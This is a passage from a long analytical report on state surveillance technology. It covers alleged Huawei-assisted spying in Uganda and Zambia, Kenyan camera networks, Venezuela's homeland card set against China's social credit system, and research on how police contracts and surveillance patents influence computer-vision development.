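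Kyagulanyi ran for president again in January 2026. State surveillance had continued to "expand significantly" during the previous year, according to *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026). Police therefore probably had more equipment than at the 2021 election, but this doesn't show that they used it against candidates or voters. The suspicion that they did rests mainly on what police did in November 2020.

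### Huawei's technicians in Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had personally helped two African governments spy on their opponents. Its sources included senior security officials who had worked directly with the employees, according to a passage quoted in Nexa's *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (2019). In Uganda, the employees allegedly helped the authorities break into Kyagulanyi's WhatsApp and Skype accounts. In Zambia, they allegedly gave police access to the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, which let police locate and arrest them. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) summarises both cases.

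Huawei replied that it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities" and called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. The Ugandan and Zambian governments also denied the report, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*.

The Zambian allegation has better support than the Ugandan one, because the ruling party had already made a similar claim in public. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) recounts that in April 2019 the Patriotic Front posted on Facebook that police officers working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers. The party may have exaggerated to frighten other critics, but the post gives reason to doubt the government's later denial. The Ugandan allegation depends more on what the security officials told the reporters.

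The *Journal* found no evidence of spying on Beijing's behalf and did not implicate Huawei's executives in China. Its report concerns phones and online accounts, so it isn't evidence about the cameras. NDTV noted, however, that the employees were in both countries to provide telecoms services and a safe-city programme. The allegation also doesn't involve training data for Huawei's models.

Later publications repeat the story in ways that can make it look better confirmed than it is. The law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary of the eleven-country study, mentions that a company's technicians reportedly helped Ugandan agencies intercept opposition messages, which appears to be the 2019 allegation again. Kisakye's article describes a report by the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness that dates the hacking to 2018 and claims it led to mass arrests before and after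 the 2021 elections. The article doesn't explain how a hack in 2018 would have led to arrests more than two years later.

### Kenya and the protests of 2024 and 2025

Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, worked on a police network of almost 2,000 cameras capable of face recognition in Nairobi and Mombasa, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. Jili (2022) writes in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* that the government's 2018 broadband strategy also served as a framework for smart-city technology.

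Kenya has much less evidence of political use than Uganda. Large protests broke out there in 2024, at first over planned tax rises, and again in 2025. In its list of the study's concerns about individual countries, CMS says that surveillance "was used to monitor activists" during these protests and that several of them were later abducted. It doesn't specify the kind of surveillance or cite a court finding or police statement.

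The timing of the abductions doesn't show that the cameras played a part, because security services can also find people through phone records, social media or informants. Control-room records of searches for particular activists shortly before they disappeared would be strong evidence that the cameras were involved. Phone-location requests covering the same hours would suggest that the agencies had tracked the activists by phone instead.

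A Kenyan court paused the rollout of Huduma Namba, a national biometric identity scheme, because the country had no working legislation to guarantee the security of the data. The judges also found nothing in place to ensure that marginalised groups would keep their access to services, and they ordered a data protection impact assessment. EPIC reports that the government appealed. The ruling did not cover the street cameras, although police could link them to such a register.

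In June 2026 Kenya's interior secretary, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced plans for cameras in Nairobi, Mombasa, Nakuru, Nyeri, Kisumu and Eldoret, all connected to command centres. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* that Murkomen cited pickpocketing, theft and gangs of young people in central Nairobi. Huawei's cameras had been in that area for years, so the government should be able to say what they achieved before it buys more.

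### Whether crime fell

Ugandan police promised in 2019 that the cameras would sharply reduce violent crime, and President Museveni called for vehicle tracking after gunmen on motorcycles committed several murders. A camera's record of a number plate and a time can give a detective a useful lead. Opposition politicians replied that the police were too corrupt and overstretched to use the footage against criminals. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, told BusinessLIVE that the project was "just a tool to track us".

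Huawei's own evidence for its Kenyan system is weak. CSIS found that police statistics did not support the company's claim of a 46% fall in crime. Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology* quotes Huawei's claim that the system "ensured zero incidents" when Pope Francis visited Nairobi in 2015. Huawei's description of the event also mentions 10,000 police officers in an area of 0.12 square kilometres, about one for every 30 people in the crowd. With that many police present, the day might have passed peacefully even without cameras.

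Roberts and Wakabi's team found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the eleven countries. But Roberts said that his team had not seen any government try to measure the systems' effectiveness, according to ADF Magazine, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage, though police may use a recording to find a suspect and then rely on witnesses or a confession at trial. Even so, governments that have committed $2 billion to these systems should be the ones to show that they work.

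Some of the critics' claims should also be treated with caution. According to Kisakye, Unwanted Witness found that crime in Kenya rose after the cameras arrived, but crime can rise for many reasons, and recorded crime can rise because more victims go to the police. The same article puts the cost of a single Zimbabwean project at $60 billion, which is surely a mistake because it exceeds the country's annual economic output. The institute's press release says Zambia and Senegal have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges, but Wakabi's own wording, that they face "relatively low terrorism threats", is easier to defend.

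Better data would not be hard to collect. Police would need to publish monthly crime figures for each neighbourhood, starting at least a year before the cameras went live, and the date each group of cameras started working. Researchers could then compare neighbourhoods that got cameras early with similar ones that got them later. Suppose robberies fell from 200 to 160 in a district with cameras and from 150 to 120 in a similar one without. Police could truthfully announce a 20% drop in the district with cameras, but the cameras probably made no difference, because robberies fell by 20% in both districts.

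The comparison would have to include nearby streets, in case thieves had only moved there, and survey data on unreported crimes. Researchers could use logs of searches, alerts, false matches, arrests and convictions to determine whether face recognition added anything to ordinary video. Kenya's six-town plan would be a good opportunity for such a test if the government installed the cameras in stages and chose the order of neighbourhoods at random.

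Logs would also help show whether governments use the systems against their opponents. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated. But opposition parties often do best in large cities, where police would want cameras anyway, so the locations would be evidence of political targeting only if they matched opposition support more closely than crime. In Zimbabwe, according to the press release, critics of the government fear being targeted with face recognition. Wakabi said in the CIVICUS interview that the authorities there do use it to suppress dissent.

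Street protests drove political change in Algeria in 2019 and 2021. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the study's section on the country, warned that more surveillance could deter future demonstrations. According to CMS, the possibility of being identified discourages people from protesting even when nobody can confirm that cameras led to an arrest.

### What the law leaves out

Biometric Update reports that almost none of the eleven countries has a law written specifically for public cameras, face recognition or AI. According to CMS, none carried out a human rights risk assessment before installing its system. Unwanted Witness writes in *Parliament's failure to regulate surveillance threatens human rights in Uganda* that the country's parliament debates and approves money for the cameras "in a legal vacuum". Uganda does have a data protection law, but Brian Byaruhanga of the digital rights organisation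 CIPESA told *The Independent* that the authorities enforce it poorly.

The study recommends laws that define what the cameras are for and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. It also recommends independent oversight bodies and limits on how long technology companies may keep data and whether they may send it abroad. The limits on companies would affect later AI models most directly, because they would block the easiest way for data to get back to those companies. These limits would work only if someone outside the police and the vendor could inspect the servers.

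Bulelani Jili, a Georgetown University researcher who studies these exports, cautioned that governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance and criminalise ordinary citizens. Morocco's data protection commission did impose a moratorium on face recognition, but it expired, and in August 2022 the government began seeking bids for a system at Rabat-Salé airport, according to Roberts.

The study also found that none of the eleven countries gives people adequate redress when a system makes a mistake or an official abuses it. A person stopped by police because of a false match would first have to learn that a camera had flagged them, which the police have little reason to disclose. They would then need access to the record, and a court or regulator with the power to correct it and award compensation. The Kenyan identity ruling shows that judges can halt a whole programme, but it did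 not give individuals a way to challenge a particular match.

Footage can also be evidence against the police, who control it. Ssenyonyi told *The Independent* that a police truck ran over Rita Nabukenya, a supporter of Kyagulanyi's party, and that the police spokesman later said the force would not release the footage.

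## Venezuela's homeland card and the export of scoring systems

Venezuela's *carnet de la patria*, or homeland card, is linked to a citizen database that a Chinese vendor helped build. Holders use the card to get subsidised food, fuel, medicine, pensions and cash, and the database also records whether they voted. When the vendor's role became public in 2018, critics feared that Venezuela was importing China's "social credit" system. There is good evidence about what the card records, weaker evidence that it changes votes, and almost no evidence that it scores anyone.

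### From Shenzhen to Caracas

In April 2008 President Hugo Chávez sent officials to Shenzhen to study China's national identity card, because millions of Venezuelans lacked the papers to vote or open a bank account. Reuters reconstructed what followed from contracts, internal documents and dozens of interviews, and the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted its investigation. Executives at ZTE, a partly state-owned telecoms company, showed the visitors cards with radio chips or QR codes that could feed a database on a person's finances, medical history and voting. Anthony Daquin, the justice ministry's top adviser on information security, said that the following year he warned colleagues about abuse. He said intelligence agents then beat him and extorted $100,000, and he fled to the United States.

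Venezuela first sought a card from Cuba, agreeing in June 2008 to pay a Cuban state company $172 million for six million cards, but the project failed. In 2016, as hunger spread, the government began handing out subsidised food boxes and hired Soltein, a company based in Mexico, to build an online platform to track them, which became the first homeland database. Radio chips cost too much, so ZTE supplied QR codes for less than $3 an account. President Nicolás Maduro introduced the card that December.

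ZTE's larger role began in 2017, after anti-government hackers broke into the database and deleted officials' accounts, including Maduro's. He then signed a $70 million contract with a state bank and Cantv, the state telecoms company, for "national security" projects that included a central homeland database and a payment app. A related contract assigned the database and app to ZTE. Reuters could not establish ZTE's share of the $70 million, so that figure is the most the company could have earned from the contract. Puyosa and Azpúrua (2026), in *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, a fact sheet for the US Congress, credit ZTE with building the platform, which is accurate only for the version that replaced Soltein's.

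The head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit said the company had no part in how the government collected or used the data. But a team of ZTE employees worked inside the Cantv unit that managed the database, and about a dozen ZTE developers worked on the database's capacity and security, so some of them could probably read the records. There is no evidence that they sent any records to China or that ZTE trained a model on them.

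### What the database holds

Reuters learned much of what the system stored in its first two years from Cantv employees and screenshots from the hack. The system held birth dates, income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media use and party membership. It also recorded whether cardholders owned a pet and whether they had attended ruling-party events.

The homeland card system has since come to record how people are connected to one another. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) examines the apps and websites through which people now use the card, known together as the Patria system. Users list household members, the health workers who treated them and the people they lend their cars to. The system also keeps records of their bank transfers, including personal details of the other party. A person who never registered can therefore be in the database because a cousin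 or a patient did. A Venezuelan interviewee confirmed this to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA.

The web address of the whole system belongs to the ruling party, the PSUV, rather than a state agency. Owning the address doesn't by itself prove that party workers can search the records, but they have had access to some of them on election days.

### Food, fuel and the red points

By late 2018 the government said that Venezuelans needed the card for pensions, medicine, food boxes and subsidised fuel, and 18 million people, more than half the population, had enrolled. Some who refused the card were denied benefits. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, told Reuters that a state doctor had denied him insulin and called him "right wing" because he had no card. A commission led by an opposition lawmaker found that the government was also withholding food boxes from some people because they had no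 card.

In the October 2017 regional elections, voters could renew their cards at kiosks called red points, which the PSUV had set up beside polling stations. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) describes how staff could see by the afternoon who had not come, and then contacted them. Some voters said they had to leave their card at the kiosk until they had cast their ballot. For the May 2018 presidential election, Maduro promised a prize to those who scanned their cards, but cardholders and people familiar with the system said it never arrived.

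Scanning a card shows whether someone turned up to vote, but not how they voted. Many people believed it showed both, and officials encouraged that belief. An organiser of food handouts in the city of Barinas told Reuters that managers had instructed her to say votes could be tracked.

The best survey evidence from this period is a telephone poll of 1,200 people, conducted just after the 2017 vote by electoral experts working for the opposition. It measured who held a card and how they voted, but the published results don't include whether anyone felt pressured. According to Penfold, 63% of the population held the card, and 31% of opposition supporters held one and voted for the government, though later in the paper the 31% applies only to opposition supporters with a card. He reads this as a sign that the card swayed votes. There is no matching figure for opposition supporters without a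 card, so we can't tell how many cardholders would have switched without one.

Other numbers in the same paper suggest a modest effect. Among people registered for food boxes, 63% voted, compared with an official turnout of 61%. Of those who voted, 60% chose the government, compared with 54% nationally. Registered households were mostly poor and urban, and Penfold says the poorest Venezuelans lean towards the government, so the six-point gap could exist without coercion. He also estimates that 656,000 votes moved from the opposition to the government between 2015 and 2017, and suspects the red points were responsible. But he accepts that ballot stuffing and real changes of mind may also explain the shift, and vote totals can't distinguish between these causes.

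Pressure at work may have mattered more than pressure at the kiosk. In *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) ran survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela in which people read appeals to vote from different senders. According to a summary by PoliSciData, respondents reacted more strongly to a boss than to a party organiser, partly because a boss controls their job. The experiments did not test the card, but the state could combine it with workplace pressure. In 2018 managers at several government offices told staff to send photographs of themselves at the polls, and a state bank sent a list of its employees to Cantv to find out who had voted.

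Any power the card had over voters seems to have faded. Before the legislative election of December 2020, Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful men in the PSUV, told a rally that those who didn't vote wouldn't eat. La Patilla (2020), an opposition-leaning news site, reported a pollster's estimate that 81% didn't vote. In 2023 a former minister, Andrés Izarra, wrote that an internal party poll of Patria beneficiaries had found only 10% willing to vote for Maduro. His claim, reported by ALnavío, is second-hand and comes from a critic. The 2024 presidential election is better evidence. The opposition candidate, Edmundo González, apparently won it in a year when about 8.2 million households were receiving government food boxes, so many recipients must have voted against the government.

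### The card since Maduro's capture

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president (Congressional Research Service, *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy*, 2026). The card and its database remained in place. In March Azpúrua and Puyosa found the Patria system still running, and in July they reported that state surveillance had changed very little apart from the closure of one intelligence centre, whose functions moved to the presidential office.

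About 20 million people, or roughly 90% of adults, have reportedly registered for the homeland card. The percentage looks doubtful because it implies 22 million adults. The same source gives the total population as about 27 million, which would leave too few children. The database may still count some of the millions who have emigrated.

Two earthquakes struck on 24 June 2026. Two days later, Rodríguez announced direct payments through Patria to people in the coastal state of La Guaira, according to the state radio report *Gobierno activa subsidio especial para guaireños por Sistema Patria* (Flores, 2026). Puyosa and Azpúrua complain that the government was collecting extra data on the population within 48 hours, while its rescue effort was minimal. Any relief agency needs to know who lives where and who has lost a home, so the collection alone isn't evidence of political use. It would be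 evidence if the questions went beyond what relief required, or if the party received the answers.

The episode also shows that the system is hard to shut down because so many households receive benefits. A household survey cited by the EUAA found that 81.7% of households received food boxes in 2025, including 63% of those that were not poor. Puyosa and Azpúrua want Washington to tie sanctions relief to dismantling the surveillance apparatus. For Patria, it would make more sense to delete the voting and party records, move the web address to a state agency and continue the payments. As a simple test, observers could check whether the red points come back at an election under the new government.

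### China's social credit system

China does not give every citizen a single national score. "Social credit" is a label for several loosely connected programmes, most of which share records between agencies and need no AI. But a Reuters investigation, cited in an OAS report on Venezuelan migrants, described the Chinese system as one that grades citizens on their behaviour, including their politics.

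The largest part of China's social credit system concerns companies. Each has an 18-digit code that links its licences, tax record and regulatory breaches, and a firm with a bad record can expect more inspections and fewer public contracts. The part that affects individuals most is the list of judgment defaulters, which the Supreme People's Court has run since 2013. Courts add people who fail to obey a ruling, typically by not paying a debt. Those on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. The claim that a low score brings such bans probably comes from these restrictions, but the list doesn't use scores, and debtors can get off it by paying.

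Some Chinese cities have run actual points schemes. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident at 1,000 points, then added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. These pilots varied widely, and many offered little beyond small perks. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities that penalties needed a legal basis. Foreign reports have also confused China's social credit system with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

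The real system can still be used against critics. The journalist Liu Hu, for instance, could not buy plane tickets after he lost a defamation case and a court put him on the defaulters' list.

### How much of the card is scoring

| | China's social credit system | Venezuela's homeland card |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Companies, and people on specific official lists | Most adults, plus people they name |
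| Main records | Licences, tax, regulatory breaches, unpaid judgments | Family, income, health, benefits, party membership, turnout |
| Score | No national one for citizens; points in some cities | None known |
| Consequences | Inspections, lost contracts, travel bans | Access to food, fuel, medicine and cash, or its loss |
| Who decides | Courts and regulators, mostly under written rules | Officials and local organisers, under unpublished criteria |
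| Use in elections | None | Scans beside polling stations |

The homeland card and China's social credit system have little in common beyond large government databases and the threat of losing something. The dates don't fit a simple copy either, since Daquin's delegation went to Shenzhen in 2008 and China didn't publish its national plan for social credit until 2014. ZTE showed the Venezuelans an identity card linked to a database, which is roughly what they eventually got.

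The card mostly works like any other benefits register, identifying people, checking what they are due and paying them. The political pressure comes mainly from the people who use the register. Party staff scan the cards, managers ask for lists, and neighbours on community councils influence who gets help. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe the case of Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old doctor sentenced to 30 years for a critical WhatsApp message. Council members who had earlier threatened to cut off her benefits decided without any software that she was disloyal, and reported her.

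None of the public contracts, screenshots and employee accounts describes a formula that turns a person's records into a rating. One could exist, since the government doesn't publish how it chooses who receives cash bonuses. Even a crude rule, such as paying only people whose cards party staff had scanned on election day, would make the card a scoring system. Azpúrua and Puyosa say that voters may get one-time bonuses and abstainers may lose benefits, but they don't estimate how often. Payment records for similar households that differed only in whether they voted would settle whether the government uses such a rule.

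*The Carnet de la Patria Can't Hold Us Down*, a 2018 opinion article in Caracas Chronicles, argued that the card would stop working as a tool of discrimination if everybody got one. More or less everybody has since got one, which makes the card a weaker badge of loyalty, but the database can still divide cardholders by turnout or party membership.

Venezuela's government was also sorting citizens by politics before it began working with ZTE. During the 2003–2004 campaign to recall Chávez, his supporters compiled the Tascón list of people who had signed the petition against him, and the later Maisanta database added political data on millions of voters. A critic in the regional newspaper Diario La Región called the homeland card a continuation of those lists, which had kept opponents out of state jobs. The newer VenApp, which the government adapted in 2024 to let people report protesters,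 runs on a Panama-based company's commercial platform. ZTE supplied capacity and technical skill, but the decision to record who voted appears to have been Venezuela's own.

### Whether anyone has imported a true scoring system

There is no well-documented case of a government importing a system that automatically gives each citizen a general score. Venezuela is usually cited as an example, but Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018) reported only a fear that the ZTE deal would bring the country closer to such a system, and no score has come to light in the eight years since.

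This negative result is weaker than it would be for cameras. Feldstein's index has no category for benefits registers, and Beraja and colleagues searched for deals in surveillance AI, so neither would reliably detect a ministry that bought scoring software as part of a welfare or cloud contract. A rating formula also can't be seen in the street, as a camera can. A tender for a citizen-scoring system would overturn the negative result, as would a leaked table with a score beside each name and a rule linking scores to benefits. Laws against social scoring, such as the EU's, already exist, although there is no known trade in it so far.

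## What police contracts and surveillance patents do to AI research

A government that buys surveillance software may affect what AI companies build next. The best evidence comes from China, where public records show which companies won police contracts and what software they released afterwards. This evidence is fairly strong about how much the companies produced, but it covers domestic sales, not exports. Other research traces computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, from academic papers into patents. It shows broadly what the field studies, but gives only indirect evidence that demand for surveillance steers it.

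### Why one set of recordings can serve many products

A company can train police software and retail software on the same video, even though an engineer can't work on both at once. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese company that wins a contract to process a police force's street video. The company trains a model to match faces from one camera to the next, then uses it to develop a product for retailers that want to follow shoppers around their stores.

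In simplified form, their model of such a company has two equations:

$$q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g) \qquad q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)$$

Here $q_g$ and $q_c$ are the amounts of new government and commercial software. Both depend on government data ($d_g$), private data ($d_p$) and other resources the company can share between products ($s$), such as software for storing large datasets. The company has to divide its staff and equipment between government software ($n_g$) and commercial software ($n_c$). Government data appears in both equations, so more police video can raise both kinds of output. Commercial output could still stay flat or fall if police work took up too many engineers, or if the company already had private video that was just as good.

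The company can benefit without keeping the police footage if it can take away a model trained on it. A rule that the footage must stay on police servers would then achieve little. The economists don't distinguish between reusing the data and reusing a model trained on it, since both have the same result for the company.

### Contracts with a lot of video and contracts with little

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The companies had 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security bodies. The economists measured output by counting the new products and major upgrades that companies must register with a government ministry. The register seems thorough, at least for Megvii, as it included all 103 releases in that company's share prospectus. A program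 sorted the products by intended customer, but it was right only about 72% of the time, so the division between government and commercial software is rough.

No record shows how much footage each company received, so the economists instead used the number of high-resolution cameras per person that governments in the area had bought by the time of the contract. They called a contract "data-rich" if that number was above the median and "data-scarce" if it was below. A dense camera network films the same face many times, which makes the recordings better training data.

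The paper covers only each company's first police contract, because later contracts may depend on how well the first went. The table shows the paper's estimates of how many more products companies had released three years after that contract.

| First police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

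The difference between the two groups estimates what richer data adds, because companies in both received the other benefits of a police contract, such as income and official connections. For both kinds of software, this difference is more than three times its standard error. But commercial products also increased after data-scarce contracts, by about three-quarters as much as after data-rich ones. Some of that increase may have happened anyway, and some may come from the money and experience that any police contract brings.

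Beraja and colleagues express the differences as increases of 20.2% for commercial software and 51.9% for government software over the level before the contract. The 51.9% figure is hard to reproduce, because their summary table lists an average of 7.8 government products per company before the first police contract, which would make the increase about 37%. The counts are therefore safer to quote than the percentages.

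Companies that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, and had released more software. However, the two groups' output followed similar paths before the contracts, and allowing for age, funding and earlier output hardly changed the result. The economists also tested whether local wealth, contract size or the contracted tasks could explain the difference, and concluded that they could not. Data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, as one would expect if companies valued the data, although stronger competition could also have pushed prices down.

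Data-rich contracts led to more software for recognising faces in video, which requires much more data than recognising them in photographs. This is the study's clearest sign that police data affects which technical problems companies work on, not just how many products they release.

### From local unrest to new software

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the same companies and contracts in *AI-tocracy* to study the effects of unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, using the GDELT news database. Only a quarter of these events were protests, but the measure is still narrower than the 12 types of event in their later study of exports. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

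Unrest and purchases might both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. The economists therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people gather but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. This makes the test less like a natural experiment than it first appears, but both methods gave an effect in the same direction.

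The purchases also seem to have helped the police limit unrest. In places with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that usually favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. AI contracts with other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

The study's best-known result is that companies produced 48.6% more software within two years of winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. This figure, from the paper's introduction, roughly matches the tables, which give an estimate of 10.7 extra products and an average of 22.1 products per company before the first contract, or 48.3%. The percentage therefore seems to compare two years of extra releases with everything a company had released before that contract, and does not mean that companies began releasing software 48.6% faster. The standard error is 3.7 products, so the true increase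 could plausibly be from about 3 to 18 products.

"Recent unrest" means only that the area had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Police contracts in calmer areas raised commercial output by a similar or slightly smaller amount. Unrest therefore seems to have raised innovation mainly by leading police to sign more contracts.

Comparing police contracts with other government contracts in the same areas gives a less certain result. Police contracts led to 9.8 more products, but the difference fell to 4.0 (standard error 3.8) after adjusting for company size and contract value. Beraja and colleagues object that police demand helps companies partly through bigger contracts, so adjusting for contract value may remove part of the effect they want to measure. The adjusted estimate was more precise when they used weather to predict unrest, at 4.1 products (standard error 1.7).

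About 3.5 of the 10.7 extra products were for governments, 5.1 were for commercial customers, and the rest had no clear customer. Government and commercial products each grew by about 55% of their earlier averages, so police contracts don't seem to have shifted companies from commercial to government work. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) argued in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, an early version of the study of data-rich contracts, that the state may shape the direction of innovation as well as its amount. Counting products by customer is a poor test of that claim, because a system that tracks shoppers counts as commercial but performs much the same task as one that tracks protesters. If companies learned to track people through police work and then sold that ability to shops, the figures would still show balanced growth.

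The products themselves were mostly modest advances, and the economists don't claim that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI.

### Domestic demand comes before exports

After a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled. That chance was very low to begin with, since the data include only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. The data also come partly from press releases, and a company with a police contract may simply get more publicity.

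In these studies, domestic police influenced what companies built, and the companies then sold abroad. Neither study tested whether a contract in Kampala or Islamabad affects the next model in the same way. A foreign contract would bring income, but would provide useful data only if the vendor could access the recordings, as in Zimbabwe's agreement to share facial data with CloudWalk.

The same method would work for exports if researchers could find enough deals. They would compare how much a vendor's releases increased after contracts that gave it access to foreign footage and after contracts that did not. A larger increase after the contracts with access would be good evidence that data from abroad shapes later products.

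David Yang, an author of both studies, has suggested that Western countries should treat access to government data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* says that face-recognition companies have languished in the United States and Europe because they lack such data. The two studies can't establish that lack of data is the reason, because they compare Chinese companies only with one another.

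### From vision papers to surveillance patents

For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint unless a source on the published version is named.

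Six researchers read 100 papers from the 2010s and 100 patents that cited them, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each technology targeted. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data | 1% | 5% |
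| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Nothing human | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the same figures Nature Asia reports for the published version. These totals include software that analyses a photograph of an office, so the 71% of papers about bodies or body parts is a better measure of interest in people themselves. The sample contained only papers that patents had cited, and other vision research may have different subjects.

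For the full collection, the team listed words that suggested a patent targeted people or the places people use. They read ten patents containing each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of the remaining words.

By this test, surveillance patents cited 50% of the 1990s papers that were cited by any patent, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. Most of that increase came from growth in patenting generally, since the number of papers cited by any patent more than tripled.

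The pattern extended well beyond face recognition, a few companies and autocracies. Kalluri and colleagues examined institutions, countries and subfields with at least ten patented papers. In 74% of the institutions, 83% of the countries and 69% of the subfields, most of the patented papers led to a surveillance patent. The United States produced the most papers that led to surveillance patents, followed by China.

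### Whether a patent mention means surveillance

A patent that cites a paper is not evidence that anyone used the research to watch people. Inventors patent many things that nobody builds, and they may cite a paper only to acknowledge earlier work. The word test also doesn't show why a technology detects people. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise human bodies, and Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a press summary of the published study, lists driverless cars and robotics among the uses of computer vision. One patent that the preprint gives as an example of targeting body parts describes a sensor that checks an authorised person's face, which could be for something as harmless as letting someone into their own office.

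The shares also look larger because the team counted a paper if even one of the patents citing it contained a word from the list. The preprint reports more than 11,000 surveillance patents, roughly half of the total. If each patent had a 48% chance of containing one of the words, independently of the others, a paper cited by three patents would have an 86% chance of counting as research used in surveillance. The 79% for the 2010s is therefore compatible with about half of the patents having nothing to do with people.

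Many computer vision methods are general-purpose. A better way to find an object's edges can help a doctor measure a tumour or help police isolate a face. If nearly every method has both surveillance and other uses, a high share of surveillance patents may show only that the methods are useful.

Kalluri and colleagues answer that they relied on what researchers and inventors wrote about their own work, so the uses they found were not accidents caused by "bad actors". They add that only 1% of the documents dealt solely with non-human data. They also argue, based on earlier scholarship about surveillance, that the mere ability to monitor people can make them afraid to speak freely. They believe their figures may be too low because vague language in some documents obscures a focus on people.

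This is a good answer for the papers they read by hand, many of which presented detecting people as a strength. It is weaker for the citation figures, because a researcher who published a method in 2005 did not write the patent that cited it in 2012. Describing a method that detects people is also different from proposing to monitor them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says more carefully that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies.

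A more convincing test would have people sort a random sample of the surveillance patents by purpose, such as policing, retail, medicine or driving. Running the same word test on patents that cite another field, such as speech recognition, would show whether computer vision is unusual. To find out whether demand influences research, researchers would also need to check whether papers on a task became more common after police spending on it rose.

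### Which tasks and labels come first

Between the 1990s and the 2010s, words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" became less typical of CVPR paper titles, while "semantic", "action" and "person" became more typical. Researchers increasingly moved from describing the geometry of a scene to recognising who was in it and what they were doing. This fits what police want from video, but also what makers of phones, cars and photo software want. Vision software had to get better at shapes and edges before it could recognise actions, so some of the change would probably have happened without police demand.

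Conference sponsorship also indicates who is interested in the research. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. It found military ties for 29% and surveillance ties for another 15%. Among sponsors in face recognition, 83% had surveillance ties, although some categories contained very few companies. Sponsors with surveillance ties were rare before about 2014, when new methods made face recognition much more accurate. The timing suggests that better technology attracted these companies at least as much as their money produced it, though Garcia and Katirai accept that their data can't show causation.

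A vendor can also take part in research more directly. In 2020, the Israeli face-recognition company AnyVision sponsored a competition for software that compares faces with less bias by gender and skin colour. The prizes totalled only €2,000, but 151 participants made more than 1,800 submissions. The competitors therefore worked on a problem that mattered to a surveillance company, using images its staff had labelled.

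Garcia and Katirai point out that Israeli authorities use AnyVision's systems on Palestinians, and infer that the company wanted better accuracy on Arab faces. They give no evidence that AnyVision put the winning methods into a product. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful stops and also make tracking more effective. A bias contest tests whether software works equally well on different groups, but not whether police should use it at all.

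In computer vision research, "object" often includes people. One paper in the sample used the word for "both interactional objects and human body parts". Another described its task as classifying objects and never mentioned people in the text, but one of its figures listed the classes "person" and "person sitting" in tiny print. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of Kalluri's co-authors, said this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. The usage has a practical basis, since the same software may draw boxes around cars, dogs and pedestrians. But it means that a search for words about people will miss some relevant papers. It also gives researchers less reason to ask whether detecting a person needs safeguards that detecting a car does not.

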